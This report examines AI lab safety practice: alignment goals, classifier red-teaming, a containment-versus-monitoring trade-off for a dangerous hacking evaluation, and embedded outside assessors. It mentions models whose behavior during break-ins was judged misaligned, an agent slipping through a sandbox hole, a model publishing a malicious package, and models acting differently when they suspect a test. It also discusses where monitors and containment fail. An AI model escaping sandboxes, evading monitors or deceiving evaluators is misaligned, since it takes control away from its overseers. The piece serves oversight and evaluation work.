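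Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive of completed and changed goals, includes an alignment goal to check systematically whether training and behavior match Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave. Anthropic retired the goal in October. The company had published alignment assessments and tested its methods on deliberately misaligned models, though less extensively than it had intended. It had also reviewed a sample of its training data and rewards, but stopped doing so routinely because the review found nothing that existing checks were missing.

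In October, Anthropic removed the only dated alignment goal from its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* while it reconsidered which goals would work best. The timing was awkward, because in September the company had concluded that its models' behavior during the break-ins was misaligned. The May version of the roadmap covered alignment alongside security, but the October version has deadlines for security, monitoring and policy and none for showing that models behave better. Anthropic still assesses its models' alignment, and dropping a check that finds nothing new can be a good use of staff.

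Anthropic also stages releases according to risk, as it did when it held back Claude Mythos Preview in April. For its current models, the Anthropic roadmap describes classifiers that guard against dangerous requests, with exemptions for trusted users. A vetted biologist might get answers that the general public would not. This reduces risk without making the model less capable, but it depends on approving the right people and keeping their accounts secure. It also does little about an agent that misbehaves on its own while working for an honest customer.

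Anthropic has met one goal that may matter for budgets by building an automated system to find ways past the classifiers that block help with biological weapons. It had previously paid outsiders to do this work. Anthropic compared the system with the best human submission for each of eight test questions on each of three generations of classifier. The system won 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied the other. It needed one or two days, while the human program had taken weeks to months. The tests covered classifiers rather than sandboxes, but they suggest that a lab can now attack its own defenses far more often than it could when every attempt needed an expert.

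### One dangerous evaluation on a limited budget

Suppose a lab has a new model that may be as good at hacking as Astra. The lab has to measure the model's abilities before it can choose safeguards for release, and it has a month to prepare. Its staff have time for about half of the following measures, which OpenAI and Anthropic have published: building an offline environment, attacking it with their own models, monitoring every run, training the model to stop safely, and setting up a team that can halt a run at any hour.

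A lab that puts containment first spends the month on the environment. It cuts off live internet access, gives each task its own login and removes services the tasks would share. In the last week, it has its strongest existing models look for a way out. It postpones the monitors and the new training. It accepts the risk that the environment has a hole nobody found and that nobody will notice when an agent uses it, as happened at OpenAI in July.

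A lab that favors monitoring makes quick repairs to its existing sandbox, postpones rebuilding the environment, and spends the month putting monitors on every run. It also trains a group of people to respond and gives them authority to stop the evaluation. It accepts the risk that an agent will do harm faster than people can react. OpenAI's targets allow up to an hour between the first flag and a decision, which is about as long as Claude Mythos 5's malicious package was public.

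Monitoring is also weakest in a hacking test, where legitimate work looks like an attack. The offline environment makes monitoring much easier, because any contact with a real outside system is then a violation.

Most of the cost of an offline environment comes at the start, while monitoring adds a cost to every run. OpenAI estimates that monitoring costs 20% as much as the inference it covers, so monitoring $10 million worth of inference would cost about $2 million. If the environment also cost $2 million to build, a figure invented for this example, the two would cost the same at that level of use. The environment would be cheaper for a lab that runs many evaluations, while monitoring could be cheaper for one that runs only a few. This comparison leaves out upkeep, and the two approaches don't protect against the same failures, so the comparison isn't enough to choose between them.

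For this evaluation, the lab should put containment first. A test of hacking ability can usually use practice targets inside the lab, so it loses little without internet access, and an escape could have severe consequences. But the lab should also keep two items from the monitoring list that need few resources. One is an alarm on any outside connection, which doesn't require an AI that understands the agent's purpose. The other is a rule that names who must stop the run when the alarm sounds. The rule takes mostly staff time, and even a strong alarm is of little use without it.

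As a smaller test, the lab could also set aside tasks that no model has solved, until someone confirms that they have solutions. Such tasks dominated the message board in July, and setting them aside would take almost no effort. The lab would lose some information about the upper limit of the model's abilities, which is what it most wants to know, so it should return to those tasks once the monitors are ready.

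Anthropic made a choice of this kind in May. It had been planning a small mock research environment to learn how its work would change under extreme security, including isolated networks. It moved the deadline for the first phase from May 15 to September 30 so that it could use the resources to speed up its long list of ordinary improvements, which it expected to do more for safety. After early discussions, it also doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years.

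Events that summer gave some support to that decision. The break-ins that Anthropic discovered in July came from a connection that a basic check would have revealed, and an early study of isolated networks would not have fixed it. By October the company had built its prototypes, mostly to measure how much the restrictions would reduce productivity, but had done little on the matching physical security. It still planned to run some of its models in isolated environments "in the near future", so the idea proved more practical than it had seemed in May. For a lab in the same position, the delay looks justified, but the study was worth finishing.

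### What outside assessors can check

Until recently, outside testers often saw a model only shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which studies whether AI models deceive or undermine their overseers, also points out that many risks depend on the controls around a model. A tester who receives only the finished model can't tell whether the company monitors all its internal agents or whether anyone responds to the alerts.

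An embedded assessor works inside the company and can look at these things. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. It compared them to bank examiners who work on site. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. It plans to publish a proposal by December 15 on how governments could support such evaluators, including who should pay them and how to protect their independence.

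OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a nonprofit that studies AI behavior) and Goodfire (a company that studies how models work internally). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes the agreements, which give the four organizations a remit covering alignment, safeguards and monitoring.

Two of the assessors have published details. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan for six people to spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or controls. They will examine whether training encourages this, whether tests can bring it out, whether it happens in internal use, and whether anyone could detect the relevant reasoning. The last question is especially useful because monitors depend on the answer. Apollo may also explain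 publicly what limits OpenAI placed on its work.

Transluce has a shorter and narrower assignment. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce staff will spend six weeks, starting in early December, reviewing how well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking. They can read raw chains of thought from a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce accepts no payment, but OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access. Transluce will report its requests and which ones OpenAI refused. This is a good safeguard because readers can then judge whether a reassuring conclusion rests on too little evidence.

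The most serious restriction is on publication. OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish any results about internal-only models. The main model in the Hugging Face breach was internal-only. If Transluce found a similar model today, it could tell the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the full report, but not the public.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks the terms fall short of the pledge Altman made on September 12. Both criticisms are fair, though the pilot is still a clear improvement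 on showing outsiders a finished model. Transluce expects a more complete assessment with deeper access in early 2027.

Some of a lab's claims are much easier for these assessors to check than others:

| What the lab claims | How an outsider could check | What could still be wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The evaluation machines are offline | Try to connect from inside | A route the tester did not think of |
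| Monitors cover every evaluation | Compare the list of runs with the monitoring records | Runs missing from the list |
| Staff stop a run promptly after a severe alert | Hold an unannounced drill | A real alert may be harder to interpret |
| The monitors catch dangerous behavior | Plant examples that only the tester knows about | New kinds of misbehavior |
| The model is aligned | Study its behavior in tests and real work | The model may behave differently when it suspects a test |

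Claims about boundaries are generally easier to check, because two testers who try the same connection should get the same answer. Judging behavior takes longer and leaves more room for disagreement. METR and OpenAI, for example, studied the same breach but emphasized different motives.

The second and third rows are also fairly easy to check, although they belong to the monitoring approach, because they concern what the company does, and that leaves records. An assessor can find out that nobody was monitoring a run, or that staff took hours to stop one after an alert, without a theory of the model's motives.

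A boundary can also be hard to check if the lab keeps it secret. Anthropic removes details from its public roadmap partly so that attackers won't learn about its current protections. Employees, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board, receive the full version. The precaution is reasonable, but the public can't tell from the roadmap which improvements Anthropic has made. An embedded assessor could test the boundary and publish whether it held, without describing how it works. Apollo and Transluce's published plans concentrate on the models' behavior and the tests for it, and neither group has announced that it will do such a test at OpenAI.
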